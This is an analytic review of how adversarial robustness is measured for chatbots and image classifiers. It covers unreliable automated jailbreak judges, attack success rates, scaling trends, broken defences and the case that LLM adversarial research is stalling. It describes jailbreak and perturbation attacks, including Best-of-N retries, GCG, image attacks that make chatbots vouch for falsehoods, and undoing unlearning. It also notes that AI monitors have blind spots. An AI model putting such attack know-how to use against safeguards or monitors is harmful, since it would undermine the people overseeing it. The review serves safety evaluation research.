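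Neither part of the formula applies well to a chatbot. Nobody has a formal definition of harm to use as $d_{\text{out}}$. People disagree about which answers are harmful, and many answers fall somewhere between a refusal and real help. Developers also forbid different things, yet some robustness tests count copying a copyrighted text as a failure even for models whose developers never trained them to avoid it. $C(x)$ also has no natural limit, since an attacker can type anything, at any length.

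Researchers can test an attack on an image classifier by letting it change the picture without limit. Its success rate should then reach 100%, because the attacker can swap in a different picture, so a lower rate means there is a mistake in the test. This check is not reliable for language models, because automated attacks often fall well short of 100% even when the model has no defence and the prompt has no limits. A low success rate can therefore mean either that the model resists attacks well or that the attack is weak.

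Progress is also hard to measure on commercial products, because companies update or withdraw them without notice. A researcher who tests a chatbot in March and again in June may get different results only because the company added a filter. Researchers who use a commercial model to grade answers have the same problem, since the grader can change between two papers.

Schwinn and colleagues want researchers to break the problem into smaller parts that they can measure well. They recommend testing each type of harm separately, using open models that others can test again, and sharing standard benchmarks and leaderboards. Ehghaghi and colleagues' results support separating the harms, because the computation needed for a successful attack on a single model varied by up to about five times between categories. However, a clean, repeatable test may be further from anything that could cause a catastrophe,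 so it would be good evidence that a result is true but weaker evidence that it matters.

### How reliable are automated judges?

Early jailbreak studies often searched each answer for stock refusal phrases and counted any answer without one as a successful attack. The invented figures below show how this affects a comparison of two attacks, each tried on 100 requests.

| Outcome (invented figures) | Attack A | Attack B |
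|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 30 | 65 |
| Gibberish or an answer to another question | 45 | 5 |
| Willing but useless answer | 20 | 5 |
| Harmful answer | 5 | 25 |
| **Success rate if every non-refusal counts** | **70%** | **35%** |
| **Success rate if only harmful answers count** | **5%** | **25%** |

Attack A produces a fifth as many harmful answers as attack B, yet it looks twice as effective. An attack that scrambles its requests is especially likely to look more effective than it is, because a model that can't interpret a request seldom refuses in the usual words.

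Most researchers now use a second language model, called a judge, to read the request and the answer and decide whether the answer is harmful. A common judge, StrongREJECT, scores answers from 0 to 1, and researchers may count anything above 0.5 as a success. Developers of such judges have usually reported close agreement with human raters.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested whether that agreement holds for answers produced by attacks. The researchers used five kinds of attack to put 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, to four open models. They kept the answers that StrongREJECT flagged as harmful and had people label 6,642 of them from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), counting 3 and above as harmful. The researchers checked 90 of the hired labellers' batches and agreed with 95% of the decisions about which answers were harmful.

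They then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these answers, half of them harmful according to the labels, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On average, the judges did only slightly better than that. The accuracy of HarmBench's own judge on answers to plain requests ranged from 45% to 58%, depending on the model that wrote them. Changing the threshold wouldn't have helped much, since one judge's AUROC on a single model's answers ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack. A panel of judges didn't solve the problem either, because for several requests the judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong.

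The title overstates the problem a little. People labelled only answers that StrongREJECT had already flagged, so the test left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. Accuracy over all answers would be much higher than a coin flip. The test also can't show how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed. But an attack success rate counts only flagged answers as successes, so errors among them matter most. By the paper's counts, only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers, or 22%, were harmful. The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers, but the counts are consistent with its statement that labels became less common from 1 to 5.

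If 22% of flagged answers are really harmful and the errors are independent, the chance that a model has given at least one harmful answer after $N$ flagged ones is $1 - 0.78^N$. This chance is 22% after one flagged answer, 71% after five and 92% after ten. Most evaluations stop at the first flagged answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request and multiplying the success rate by the share of flagged answers that people confirm.

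Attacks that try many times gain the most from a judge's mistakes. One of the five, Best-of-N, makes slight changes to a request and tries again, up to 10,000 times. Suppose the model never gives a harmful answer, and the judge wrongly flags one answer in a thousand. Over 10,000 tries, each request would produce about ten false successes, so the attack would almost certainly be counted as successful on every request. In one of the study's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks before correction and the lowest afterwards. An attack that uses the judge's score to improve its prompts may also learn to fool the judge, as a model in training can learn to fool its reward model. For this reason, Nasr's team checked all of their successful attacks by hand, which makes their figures of over 90% more believable.

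Human labels are also an imperfect measure of harm. The labellers in this study judged whether the model was willing to help, so instructions that would never work could still count as harmful.

### Small samples and hidden settings

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) examines sources of error at every stage of LLM safety testing, starting with sample size. Common sets of jailbreak requests contain 100 to 500 items, and some papers use as few as 40. If an attack works on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. If two defences, each tested on its own 150 requests, have attack success rates of 50% and 40%, the 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 11 points.

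Success rates depend as much on settings that papers may not mention. Beyer's team ran one well-known attack on one Llama model under several set-ups that a careful researcher might choose, changing details such as the template that formats the conversation and the model's numerical precision. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Without a system message (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), it was 47%. The team also had two popular judges grade more than five million answers, and the resulting success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models.

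Beyer and colleagues propose these guidelines:

- Use larger sets of requests, run all of them, and report the uncertainty.
- Publish every setting that affects the result.
- Compare attacks at the same budget or the same success rate, and separate attacks that get one try from those that get many.
- Report how often a defended model refuses harmless requests.
- Sample several answers to each prompt, as real users would see them, and don't test only the single most likely answer.
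- Use more than one judge, and check about 100 answers by hand for each new attack or defence.

The guideline on harmless requests matters because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a similar flaw in R-Judge, a test of whether models can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents at work. R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are right. If a fraction $\pi$ of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" gets

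$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a model that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.690. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models tested, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. A reviewer can often find this kind of flaw in a few minutes by calculating the score a model would get if it ignored its input.

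Beyer's team also gives the case for tolerating some of these problems. Small tests need few resources, so more people can try more ideas, and image generation improved quickly even though its standard metrics were poor. This argument is convincing for large effects, because noise and bad settings could not plausibly turn a 1% success rate into 95%. But claims that one defence beats another by a few points are common, and many would not hold up if tested under the guidelines.

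### Separating safety from capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked how far safety tests measure something other than general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put them in a table $B$ with one row per model and one column per test. They rescaled each column to have mean 0 and variance 1. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted mix of tests, $PC_1$, along which the models differ most, and the capability score of model $i$ is

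$$c_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

The capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the whole table. The last step is to rank the models by capability score and by their score on a safety test, where higher always means safer, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and Ren's team called anything below 0.4 low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another.

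About half of the safety tests correlated highly with capability. Tests of adversarial robustness split into two groups. For the two image tests in the table, the capability measure is accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs.

| Test | What the model faces | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Natural photographs that classifiers find hard | 0.98 |
| ANLI | Language questions that earlier models got wrong | 0.82 |
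| AdvGLUE | Language questions with typos, swapped words and paraphrases | 0.66 |
| AdvGLUE++ | Stronger changes of wording | 0.46 |
| GCG | Jailbreak text found by computation | −0.28 |
| Human jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that people wrote | −0.31 |
| PGD | Tiny pixel changes calculated to fool a classifier | −0.42 |
| TAP | Jailbreaks that another language model wrote | −0.43 |

AdvGLUE adds attacks to GLUE, an ordinary language test. Scores on the GLUE questions without attacks correlated with capability at 0.62, almost the same as scores on AdvGLUE. A high AdvGLUE score is therefore mostly a sign of a good language model. More capable models did slightly worse on the jailbreak tests, so capability can't explain better scores on those.

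"Slightly" may be wrong, because with 26 models, a measured correlation of −0.31 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.63 to 0.08. Wang and colleagues had this problem in their own work. Among the first seven models they tested, those that best recognised harmless records tended to be worse at avoiding harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, either positive or negative.

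A low correlation doesn't make a test good. AgentHarm, a test of whether agents will carry out harmful tasks, scores how much of each task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails gets the same credit for safety as one that refuses. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of Wang's 18 models, but it was also one of the weakest on difficult science questions and recognised only 4% of R-Judge's harmless records as harmless. A developer can't tell from the AgentHarm score alone whether the model was unwilling to do the harmful tasks or incapable of doing them.

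A test also may not measure what its name suggests. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 56 tests on 53 models and found that safety tests meant to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

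### Reporting both gains

In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended that researchers who claim a safety gain also measure how their method affects general capability. A method that improves both equally may only have made the model smarter, and a smarter model can be safer in some ways and more dangerous in others. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore want to see a better balance between safety and capability.

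Their example is anomaly detection, noticing that an input is unlike anything the system has seen before. They plotted image classifiers' accuracy on ImageNet against their ability to detect anomalies. More accurate ordinary classifiers also detected anomalies better, so the points followed a rising trend. One method raised both scores but left the model on the trend, no safer than its accuracy would predict. But it was also possible to improve detection with little change in accuracy, which moves a model above the trend.

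The distance above the trend can be written as

$$e = s - (a + bc)$$

where $s$ is the safety score, $c$ is the capability score, and $a + bc$ is the safety score that existing models of the same capability would lead us to expect. Suppose each extra point of accuracy usually comes with 1.5 points of anomaly detection. A method that adds 2 points of accuracy and 3 points of detection has gained nothing beyond the trend. A method that adds 3 points of detection and leaves accuracy alone has gained all 3.

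This calculation is less necessary when researchers test the same model with and without a defence, because capability then stays roughly fixed. Comparisons between different models are more likely to mislead, such as when a company announces that its new model is safer than the last. Ren's team gives the example of the Brier score, a standard measure of how well a model's stated confidence matches its results. It works well for comparing two methods on one model, but across the language models they tested, it had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. Ren and colleagues doubt that people will follow rules about the proper use of a test once it becomes popular, and would prefer tests on which a more capable model gains no advantage.

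Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study certain safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that plenty of neglected problems don't require them, and that other people will build the more capable models anyway.

### Does robustness grow with scale?

A correlation across models from different companies mixes the effect of size with the effects of training data and safety work. FAR.AI ran a cleaner test, reported in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), by attacking models of many sizes from the same family. The team used up to ten models from the Pythia family, the largest more than a thousand times the size of the smallest, and several from the Qwen2.5 family. They trained most of the models as classifiers, for instance to label an email as spam or not, so nobody had to judge whether an answer was harmful. The attacks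 added a short string of text to the input.

Among models without safety training, larger ones were harder to attack on some tasks but not on others. When the task was to sort film reviews into positive and negative, the attack success rate fell from almost 100% for the smallest Pythia model to under 20% for the largest. On spam, one model was easier to attack than another, despite being more than 50 times larger. On a task comparing the lengths of two words, size made no visible difference. An earlier FAR.AI post on the project, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, reports that chance differences in training could outweigh a doubling of model size, and sometimes a tenfold increase.

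Adversarial training, which trains the model on attacks against it, worked much more reliably. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation. They were also more robust when the attack text was moved from the end of the input to a position near the end. No model of any size was reliably robust when the text was moved to the beginning.

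The team then asked who gains if attackers and defenders both get more computing power. If the defender spends $D$ on adversarial training, the computation $A$ that an attacker needs to keep the same success rate grows roughly as

$$A \propto D^{\,s}$$

For every model size they studied, $s$ was below 1. If $s$ were 0.5, a defender who doubled spending would force the attacker to spend only 41% more. But larger models started from a better position, and Howe and colleagues think defence could eventually win if this trend continues. Gleave (2024) was less hopeful in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, an earlier talk about the project. He said that defenders had to spend orders of magnitude more than attackers, and that the balance hardly changed with size because larger models are harder to exploit but also more worth exploiting. The comparison also depends on how often each side has to spend,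 since the defender trains the model once while the attacker must spend on each input, unless the attacker finds a jailbreak that works on all of them.

Later work on language models also shows that the answer depends on the attack. Ehghaghi's team compared Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Reaching a 50% success rate against the larger model took 20 times as much computation for an attack that searches for a string of text, but only 2.8 times as much for one that uses ready-made templates. A good part of the 20-fold increase comes from running a model 14 times as large. Gleave expects that more capable models may even do worse against jailbreaks that use persuasion or role-play. Letting a model think for longer can help, but *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that for models that read images, the benefit depended heavily on how closely the attacked inputs resembled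 the training data.

### If capability brings the gain, does it still count?

If a more capable model makes fewer mistakes on misspelled questions, its users are better off wherever the gain came from. A developer deciding whether to replace an old spam filter should therefore count the gain in full. But a funder judging what a research project achieved should not count it in full, because the gain would have arrived with the next model even if nobody had funded the project.

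A model's robustness score can also improve while its catastrophic risk rises. Ren's team used tests of knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks, scored so that less knowledge counts as safer. These scores had correlations with capability between −0.81 and −0.88, so more capable models tended to know more that an attacker could use. In the risk equation, if a new model were 30% less vulnerable to attack but twice as hazardous when an attack succeeds, its risk would be $0.7 \times 2 = 1.4$ times that of the old model.

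A high correlation between capability and robustness doesn't prove that capability caused the gain. Companies may put most of their safety work into their most capable models. Robustness would then rise with capability, but the gain would disappear if the companies stopped that work. In tests by Howe's team, refusing harmful requests was the only task on which every larger model was more robust, and the models in that test had already had safety training. The team thinks this training explains the pattern, because larger models learn more from each example of an attack. To tell whether capability or safety training caused the gain, researchers would have to compare models of the same size with and without the training. Ren's team would count a method that makes robustness grow with capability as a success, because researchers could then move on to other problems.

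Evidence from 2026 suggests that capability alone does not protect the best-defended models. In July, FAR.AI found that four leading models differed widely in how well they resisted jailbreaks, and attributed the differences to known defences that only some companies had adopted. The negative correlations in the table may also be out of date, because Ren's team measured them in 2024 on models without the separate classifiers that now protect some of the most capable ones. Repeating the measurement on today's products might well show capability and jailbreak resistance rising together, because of the classifiers.

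## What did a decade of research on adversarial examples achieve?

Researchers learned to distrust robustness figures long before they began testing chatbots. From 2013 on, much of adversarial machine learning focused on making image classifiers withstand tiny changes to a picture. Thousands of papers used much the same rules and the same score, so their achievements are unusually easy to judge. They also give some idea of what to expect from the similar work on language models that people now justify by citing catastrophic risk.

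### A problem chosen for its simplicity

In December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make an image classifier give a wrong answer by changing a picture too slightly for people to notice. They called such pictures adversarial examples. The same altered picture often fooled other networks, even ones with a different number of layers or different training data, so the fault didn't lie in one badly trained model. In 2014, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that much simpler linear classifiers have the same weakness. They took the results to suggest that classifiers with excellent test scores had not learned the concepts behind the labels.

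To study this, researchers needed a rule for what an attacker may do. The usual rule gives the attacker a picture $x$ with the correct label $y$ and allows a change $\delta$ that alters no pixel by more than $\epsilon$. A classifier $f$ then gets the score

$$\text{robust accuracy} = P_{(x,y)}\big[f(x+\delta)=y \ \text{ for every allowed } \delta\big]$$

The most popular test set was CIFAR-10, which contains small pictures in ten classes, such as horses, ships and trucks. The usual limit on the change to each pixel is $\epsilon = 8/255$, or eight steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

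In practice, researchers report the accuracy that remains after the best attack they tried, so a weak attack makes any defence look good.

According to *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant adversarial examples to be a toy problem that would be easy to score, and hoped that a solution would carry over to harder problems.

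### Seven of nine defences, then thirteen of thirteen

Most attacks on image classifiers use the model's gradient, which indicates how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error. A defence can therefore look strong just by making the gradient useless to attackers, even though the same images would still fool the model.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, looked for this fault in nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were claimed to resist an attacker who knew everything about the model. Seven relied on useless gradients. The team broke six of those completely, cutting accuracy under attack to 9% or less, and broke the seventh partly. The other two defences used adversarial training. The better one, by Madry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when changes to each image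 were held to about the usual limit, and the claims made for it held up.

The team also listed warning signs that a reader can check without writing an attack. Two examples are a crude one-step attack beating a longer search, and an attacker who knows nothing about the model beating one who knows everything. If either happens, the supposedly stronger attack isn't working properly.

Two years later, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) repeated the exercise with thirteen newer defences. Almost no defence papers had used adaptive attacks in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. The team still got past all thirteen defences using only well-known techniques. Many of the defences' developers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

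The team chose these defences from top-conference papers to illustrate different ideas, not at random, though it chose them before attacking them and reported every result. Even if the sample had been random, thirteen failures out of thirteen would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with up to about a fifth of all defences withstanding attack. The result still reflects badly on peer review, which every one of these papers had passed.

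In a blog post about the project, Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, wrote that he had expected a clear yes and couldn't give one. What worried him most was that the defences failed for the old reason. Several papers argued at length that they had not merely broken the gradient, and they had. He blamed three things:

- Testing a defence properly is hard, especially for people without a security background.
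- Each major conference was getting 50 to 100 defence papers, too many for the few reviewers able to check them, so some bad ones got through by luck.
- A researcher who has spent six months on a defence has little reason to break it, because conferences rarely accept negative results.

He also complained that reviewers wanted defences to work against every kind of attacker, so they rejected papers with modest, believable claims and accepted papers with sweeping claims that turned out to be wrong. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) describes the pattern as a game of cat and mouse. Each defence addresses particular attacks, and the next attacker needs only one undefended route.

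### A minus sign and a plateau

Carlini returned to the subject in a 2024 talk to AI alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He said the field's researchers had written more than 9,000 papers in ten years and made very limited progress on this one small problem. He supported this with an example of bad work and a chart of the best work in the field.

The bad example was a defence from that year's IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the top conferences in computer security. Its classifier got 92% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures right. When Carlini ran the defenders' own attack, which should have lowered accuracy, it rose to 100% on the pictures he tried. He then changed one character in the test to reverse the direction of the attack, leaving the defence as it was, and accuracy fell to 5%.

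Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, examines a defence called Sabre, which was supposed to cut the success rate of the best attacks from 29% to 11%. He found a mistake in the evaluation code, and correcting it brought the defence's accuracy under attack to 0%. Its creators then revised the code three times, and he broke each new version, the last by adding a minus sign. The creators also gave conflicting accounts of which version they had used for the original experiments.

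Reviewers could have caught the problem without running any code. On one set of speech recordings, the paper reported 83.6% accuracy with no attack and 95.7% under attack. It also reported about 93% accuracy against an attacker allowed to turn every picture plain grey, which no classifier could achieve. Carlini got GPT-4 to identify both flaws by giving it parts of the paper and a published checklist for such evaluations. He had told it where to look, but a reviewer with the same checklist could have found them too.

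In 2020, the trend in the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack, a standard set of automated attacks, pointed to about 90% within a few years. By 2024 it had flattened. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) raised the record from 71% to 74% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, using a larger computing budget and 300 million artificial training pictures. The best classifiers get nearly all unaltered pictures right.

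They also estimated that with more computation, the existing methods' accuracy under attack would level off near 90%. Reaching that level would require about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, which is up to a billion times what their own record model used and would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time.

People scored only about 90% on the attacked pictures too. In roughly a tenth of cases, the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fit. A picture labeled "horse", for example, no longer looked like a horse. So after ten years, part of the remaining gap in accuracy came from rules that still counted the original label as correct.

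If 90% is the highest possible score, the rise from 47% in 2018 to 74% in 2024 closed about 60% of the gap to that ceiling, which makes the record look a little better than Carlini's summary of it. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different attacks. But nearly all of the gain came from one method, adversarial training, which was already in use at the start, and the hundreds of other ideas contributed little to the score.

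### Would a real attacker bother?

Solving the toy problem might not have helped much either. Gilmer and colleagues looked for real situations that matched this literature's rules, which require an attacker to start from a given picture and make only changes people can't see. They sorted attackers by what limits them.

| What limits the attacker | Real example |
|---|---|
| The change must be invisible even beside the original | None found |
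| The content must survive | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| The result must not look suspicious | A banned person in disguise walking past cameras and guards |
| The input must do a certain job | Spam that still advertises, or malware that still runs |
| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

The most common example in the research papers was a stop sign altered so subtly that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer's team responded with a photograph of a knocked-over stop sign. Knocking down a sign takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light, and car makers have to plan for missing signs anyway.

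They also proposed the "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes the model gets the next picture wrong. Many defences made this attack more likely to work because they made the classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often attackers turn up. Suppose a defence lowers ordinary accuracy from $a_0$ to $a_1$ and raises accuracy under attack from $r_0$ to $r_1$. If a share $p$ of inputs comes from attackers, the defence gives more correct answers overall when

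$$p > \frac{a_0-a_1}{(a_0-a_1)+(r_1-r_0)}$$

A defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by 3 points and raises it on attacked inputs by 40 is worth using once attackers supply about 7% of the inputs. In a comparison of actual defences that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, the threshold for one defence was 7.1%, and another was never the best choice. The formula counts all mistakes equally, which is wrong for a catastrophe, where one successful attack may outweigh millions of small errors. It also assumes that attackers use the attack the defence was built for. If they do something else, the gain $r_1-r_0$ may be zero, and the defence is then not worth the lost accuracy, whatever share of inputs attackers supply.

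Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with part of this. He thought the number of inputs that fool a model matters less than whether an attacker can easily find them and reuse them against other models. Inputs made with small changes to pixels are easy to find and reuse. He also thought basic research on them might later matter for security.

Four years later, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, including staff from Meta and Norton, collected evidence about what attackers really do. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022) examined a commercial system that detects phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the system was unsure about 9,174 pages. Two of the researchers reviewed 4,600 of them and found 100 that might have been built to fool it. These pages used simple tricks, such as writing the company's name in an unusual style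 (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) or cropping (20). The researchers found no sign that anyone had used gradients.

The researchers admit that they can't be certain of this without asking the attackers. Their sample is also limited to pages that were sent for review because the detector was unsure about them, so it would miss any adversarial example good enough to make the detector confident that the page was harmless. The study is strong evidence that simple tricks are common, but it provides less evidence about whether sophisticated ones are rare.

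Apruzzese's team also described how Facebook fights spam. The system checks whether a script is behind an action, then whether the account is fake or stolen, and then whether its behaviour is abnormal. Classifiers judge the content itself only after these checks. Most papers attack a content classifier that has no other defences around it and answers every query. A real spammer has to get through all four layers and usually can't tell which one stopped an attempt.

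Query counts, the usual measure of how much effort an attack takes, leave out skilled human time, which was the largest part of the effort in a contest to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors. Four teams achieved a perfect score. The winners needed only 320 queries, compared with 9,982 for the fourth-place team, but their entry took two people until the last day of the six-week contest. The third-place team was one person, who finished on day 12.

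Little of the research on adversarial examples dealt with practical security problems. Of 88 papers on the subject at the four top security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 63% reported tests on images and only 5% on malware, phishing or network intrusion, while one in five included a test of a real system.

Goodfellow's guess about later uses has since proved right. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) found a setting where it matters that the changes to an image are invisible. People now ask chatbots whether a news photo is real or which product to buy, and they assume that the chatbot sees the same picture they do. An attacker who alters what the chatbot sees can get a trusted assistant to vouch for a falsehood, and the user has no way to notice. The team used a technique from 2016 to fool products built on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus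 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2. In hundreds of attempts to make models misidentify people or let forbidden images through, success rates ran from 22% to 100%. Training a model to refuse bad requests doesn't help, because the model misperceives the image and then responds appropriately to what it perceives.

That seriously challenges the claim that the weakness is harmless, but it is a weaker argument about catastrophic risk. The team tested attacks that cause misinformation, damaged reputations, commercial fraud and forbidden images. The paper shows that these attacks work, but not that criminals have used them.

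### The case that language models made things worse

Most of the field has moved on to language models. In *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, a position paper at ICML 2026, another leading machine learning conference, Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr warn that a second decade of research may make as little progress as the first. They say that the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. They had published much the same argument in 2025 under a milder title.

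Researchers lack a formula for harm, and they also can't agree on what counts as an attack. If a user types in a dangerous text and the model repeats it, the model has produced dangerous text, but nobody has learned anything about its safety. At the other extreme, some researchers now let the attacker retrain the model. That would have been pointless with image classifiers, since anyone can ruin a classifier by retraining it.

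Solutions are harder to find for jailbreaks than for image attacks because gradients are a much poorer guide to changing text, which comes in separate words, than to changing pixels. People now often find the best attacks, so a defender can't just train against the strongest attack a computer can find. Researchers have also proved that some defences work against small pixel changes, but they have no comparable proofs for jailbreaks.

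Rando and colleagues point out another problem with using automated judges to evaluate defences. If a defence filters a model's answers using a system much like the judge that later scores them, it will get a nearly perfect score, because the filter catches what the judge would catch and the judge overlooks what the filter misses.

Two of the six case studies bear most directly on catastrophe. One is about open-weight models that are supposed to stay harmless even after someone retrains them. If this worked, the protection would hold even for models that people have already downloaded. But the attacker can change both the input and the model. A tester therefore has to search over the model's weights, which often have a thousand times as many dimensions as the inputs, and has many more settings to get wrong. Attackers have already broken many of the proposed methods.

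The other is unlearning, which used to mean removing the influence of particular training examples, so that the model would be indistinguishable from one that had never seen them. Researchers could define that goal exactly, and for ordinary classifiers they had exact solutions. Now they want to remove everything a model knows about biological weapons and keep its knowledge of virology, but nobody can draw a precise line between the two. A model that no longer answers questions about weapons may also still have the knowledge, and other researchers have recovered it from models that seemed to have lost it. The methods that would do most against catastrophic misuse are therefore among the hardest to test.

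Rando and colleagues discuss four opposing views.

Some researchers think the difficulty is a good sign, because the field has finally moved from toy problems to real security problems. Others think jailbreaks may be easier to stop than adversarial images, because a chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the context, while a classifier must still recognise real guacamole. The paper argues in response that an attacker can split a forbidden question into several innocent ones.

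More practically, developers can stack imperfect defences and keep the details secret. Rando and colleagues accept that this protects users, but they worry that outsiders can't test such systems properly. Facebook's four layers of defence suggest that stacking works quite well against spammers. It may work less well against an attacker who needs to succeed only once, and secrecy makes this harder to check.

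Finally, the paper addresses the common view that models are getting harder to attack. It argues that this may be true of typical attacks and hardly true of the worst ones, and that nobody can measure progress well enough to be sure. This last point conflicts with the paper's title, because if nobody can measure progress, nobody can show that there has been none. The text makes a weaker claim than the title, that the work "may be failing to produce meaningful progress." FAR.AI's jailbreak tests of July 2026 are at least some evidence of improvement against known techniques, though not against the worst case.

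It proposes that researchers should state whether their paper studies a real vulnerability or tries to advance scientific understanding, and that reviewers should judge it on those terms. If the danger is clear and immediate, a demonstration is useful even when nobody can measure the harm exactly. If the aim is understanding, the researchers should choose a narrow, precisely defined problem, like the pixel problem.

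This would make many papers easier to judge, and a funder could adopt it immediately. But the pixel problem was precisely defined and still took up a decade, and Gilmer and colleagues noted as early as 2018 that its best solutions did not carry over to other kinds of attack. A narrow problem also needs an argument that solving it would help with something broader. Rando and colleagues argue, for example, that a field unable to solve the simple problem has little hope with the hard one. That argument holds if safety depends on a robust model, but it is less convincing if safety comes from monitoring, identity checks and limits on what a fooled model can do. In his talk, Carlini similarly told alignment researchers that "you're going to lose" if your problem requires solving adversarial examples first, and advised them to pick problems that don't.

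### Too many attacks, or too few good defences?

One explanation for the poor results is that researchers favour attacks over defences. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Youqian Zhang (2026) sorted the papers cited in 16 surveys of AI security and privacy and found 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The ratio was 2.10 to 1 among papers from security conferences and journals, and 1.12 to 1 among those from AI venues. Apruzzese also found a focus on attacks, which were the subject of 72% of the 88 papers from security conferences.

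Zhang thinks incentives explain much of this. An attack only has to work once, on one model, under conditions the researcher picks, but people expect a defence to work against everything without making the model slower or less useful. A university lab can also show that a system fails, while protecting a product may take a company's engineers.

The overall ratio of attack to defence papers depends heavily on which surveys are included. Based on Zhang's counts for each survey, the ratio is 1.4 to 1 before removing papers that appear in more than one survey. It would be 1.9 to 1 without one survey of provable defences, which cites 162 defence papers, and 1.1 to 1 without one survey of black-box attacks, which cites 172 attack papers and five defence papers. Zhang acknowledges that the count reflects what survey writers chose to cite and covers topics such as safety and alignment poorly. It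 also misses defences that companies use but never publish.

The ratio would be hard to interpret even if it were exact. Zhang doesn't claim that the two numbers should be equal, and considers the view that a young field should map threats before trying to stop them. The field may also have enough ideas for defences but too few people turning them into products. Nor does the ratio measure whether the defences work. In 2020, conferences were each getting 50 to 100 papers on defences against adversarial examples, and the thirteen that Tramèr's team picked from the accepted ones all failed. More papers as weak as those thirteen would have improved the ratio without protecting anyone, because the field lacked defences that someone had seriously tried to break.

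### What carried over

The clearest gain is that researchers learned how to test a defence. They now have adaptive attacks, lists of warning signs, standard automated attacks and a public checklist, all of which apply to language models in some form. In 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke most of 12 published defences for language models using the approach Athalye's team had used seven years earlier.

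The same example shows how poorly the knowledge has spread, since researchers should have known the lesson long before 2025. Carlini also co-wrote the re-examinations from 2018, 2020, 2024 and 2025. Re-examinations that depend so much on one person and his collaborators can't cover a field that produces thousands of papers a year.

The warning about a basic weakness has lasted better than any of the defences. The weakness Szegedy's team noticed in 2013 was still present in commercial products in 2026. Anyone who plans to have one AI system judge or monitor another therefore has good reason to expect blind spots, and the experiments with Go programs support this. Carlini's argument that a failed attack is also evidence about accidents comes from this work too. But a warning lowers risk only if it changes what people build, and Carlini himself says GPT-4 would have been the same without it.

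The field's researchers moved to work on language models more easily than its algorithms did. Rando and Carlini now work at Anthropic, where they are close to decisions about safeguards. Adversarial training is also used on language models, usually against known attacks. The automated search methods that worked well on images have been less useful on text. Carlini said that text might still be easier to defend than images because it has far fewer possible inputs, though a defence would be harder to check.

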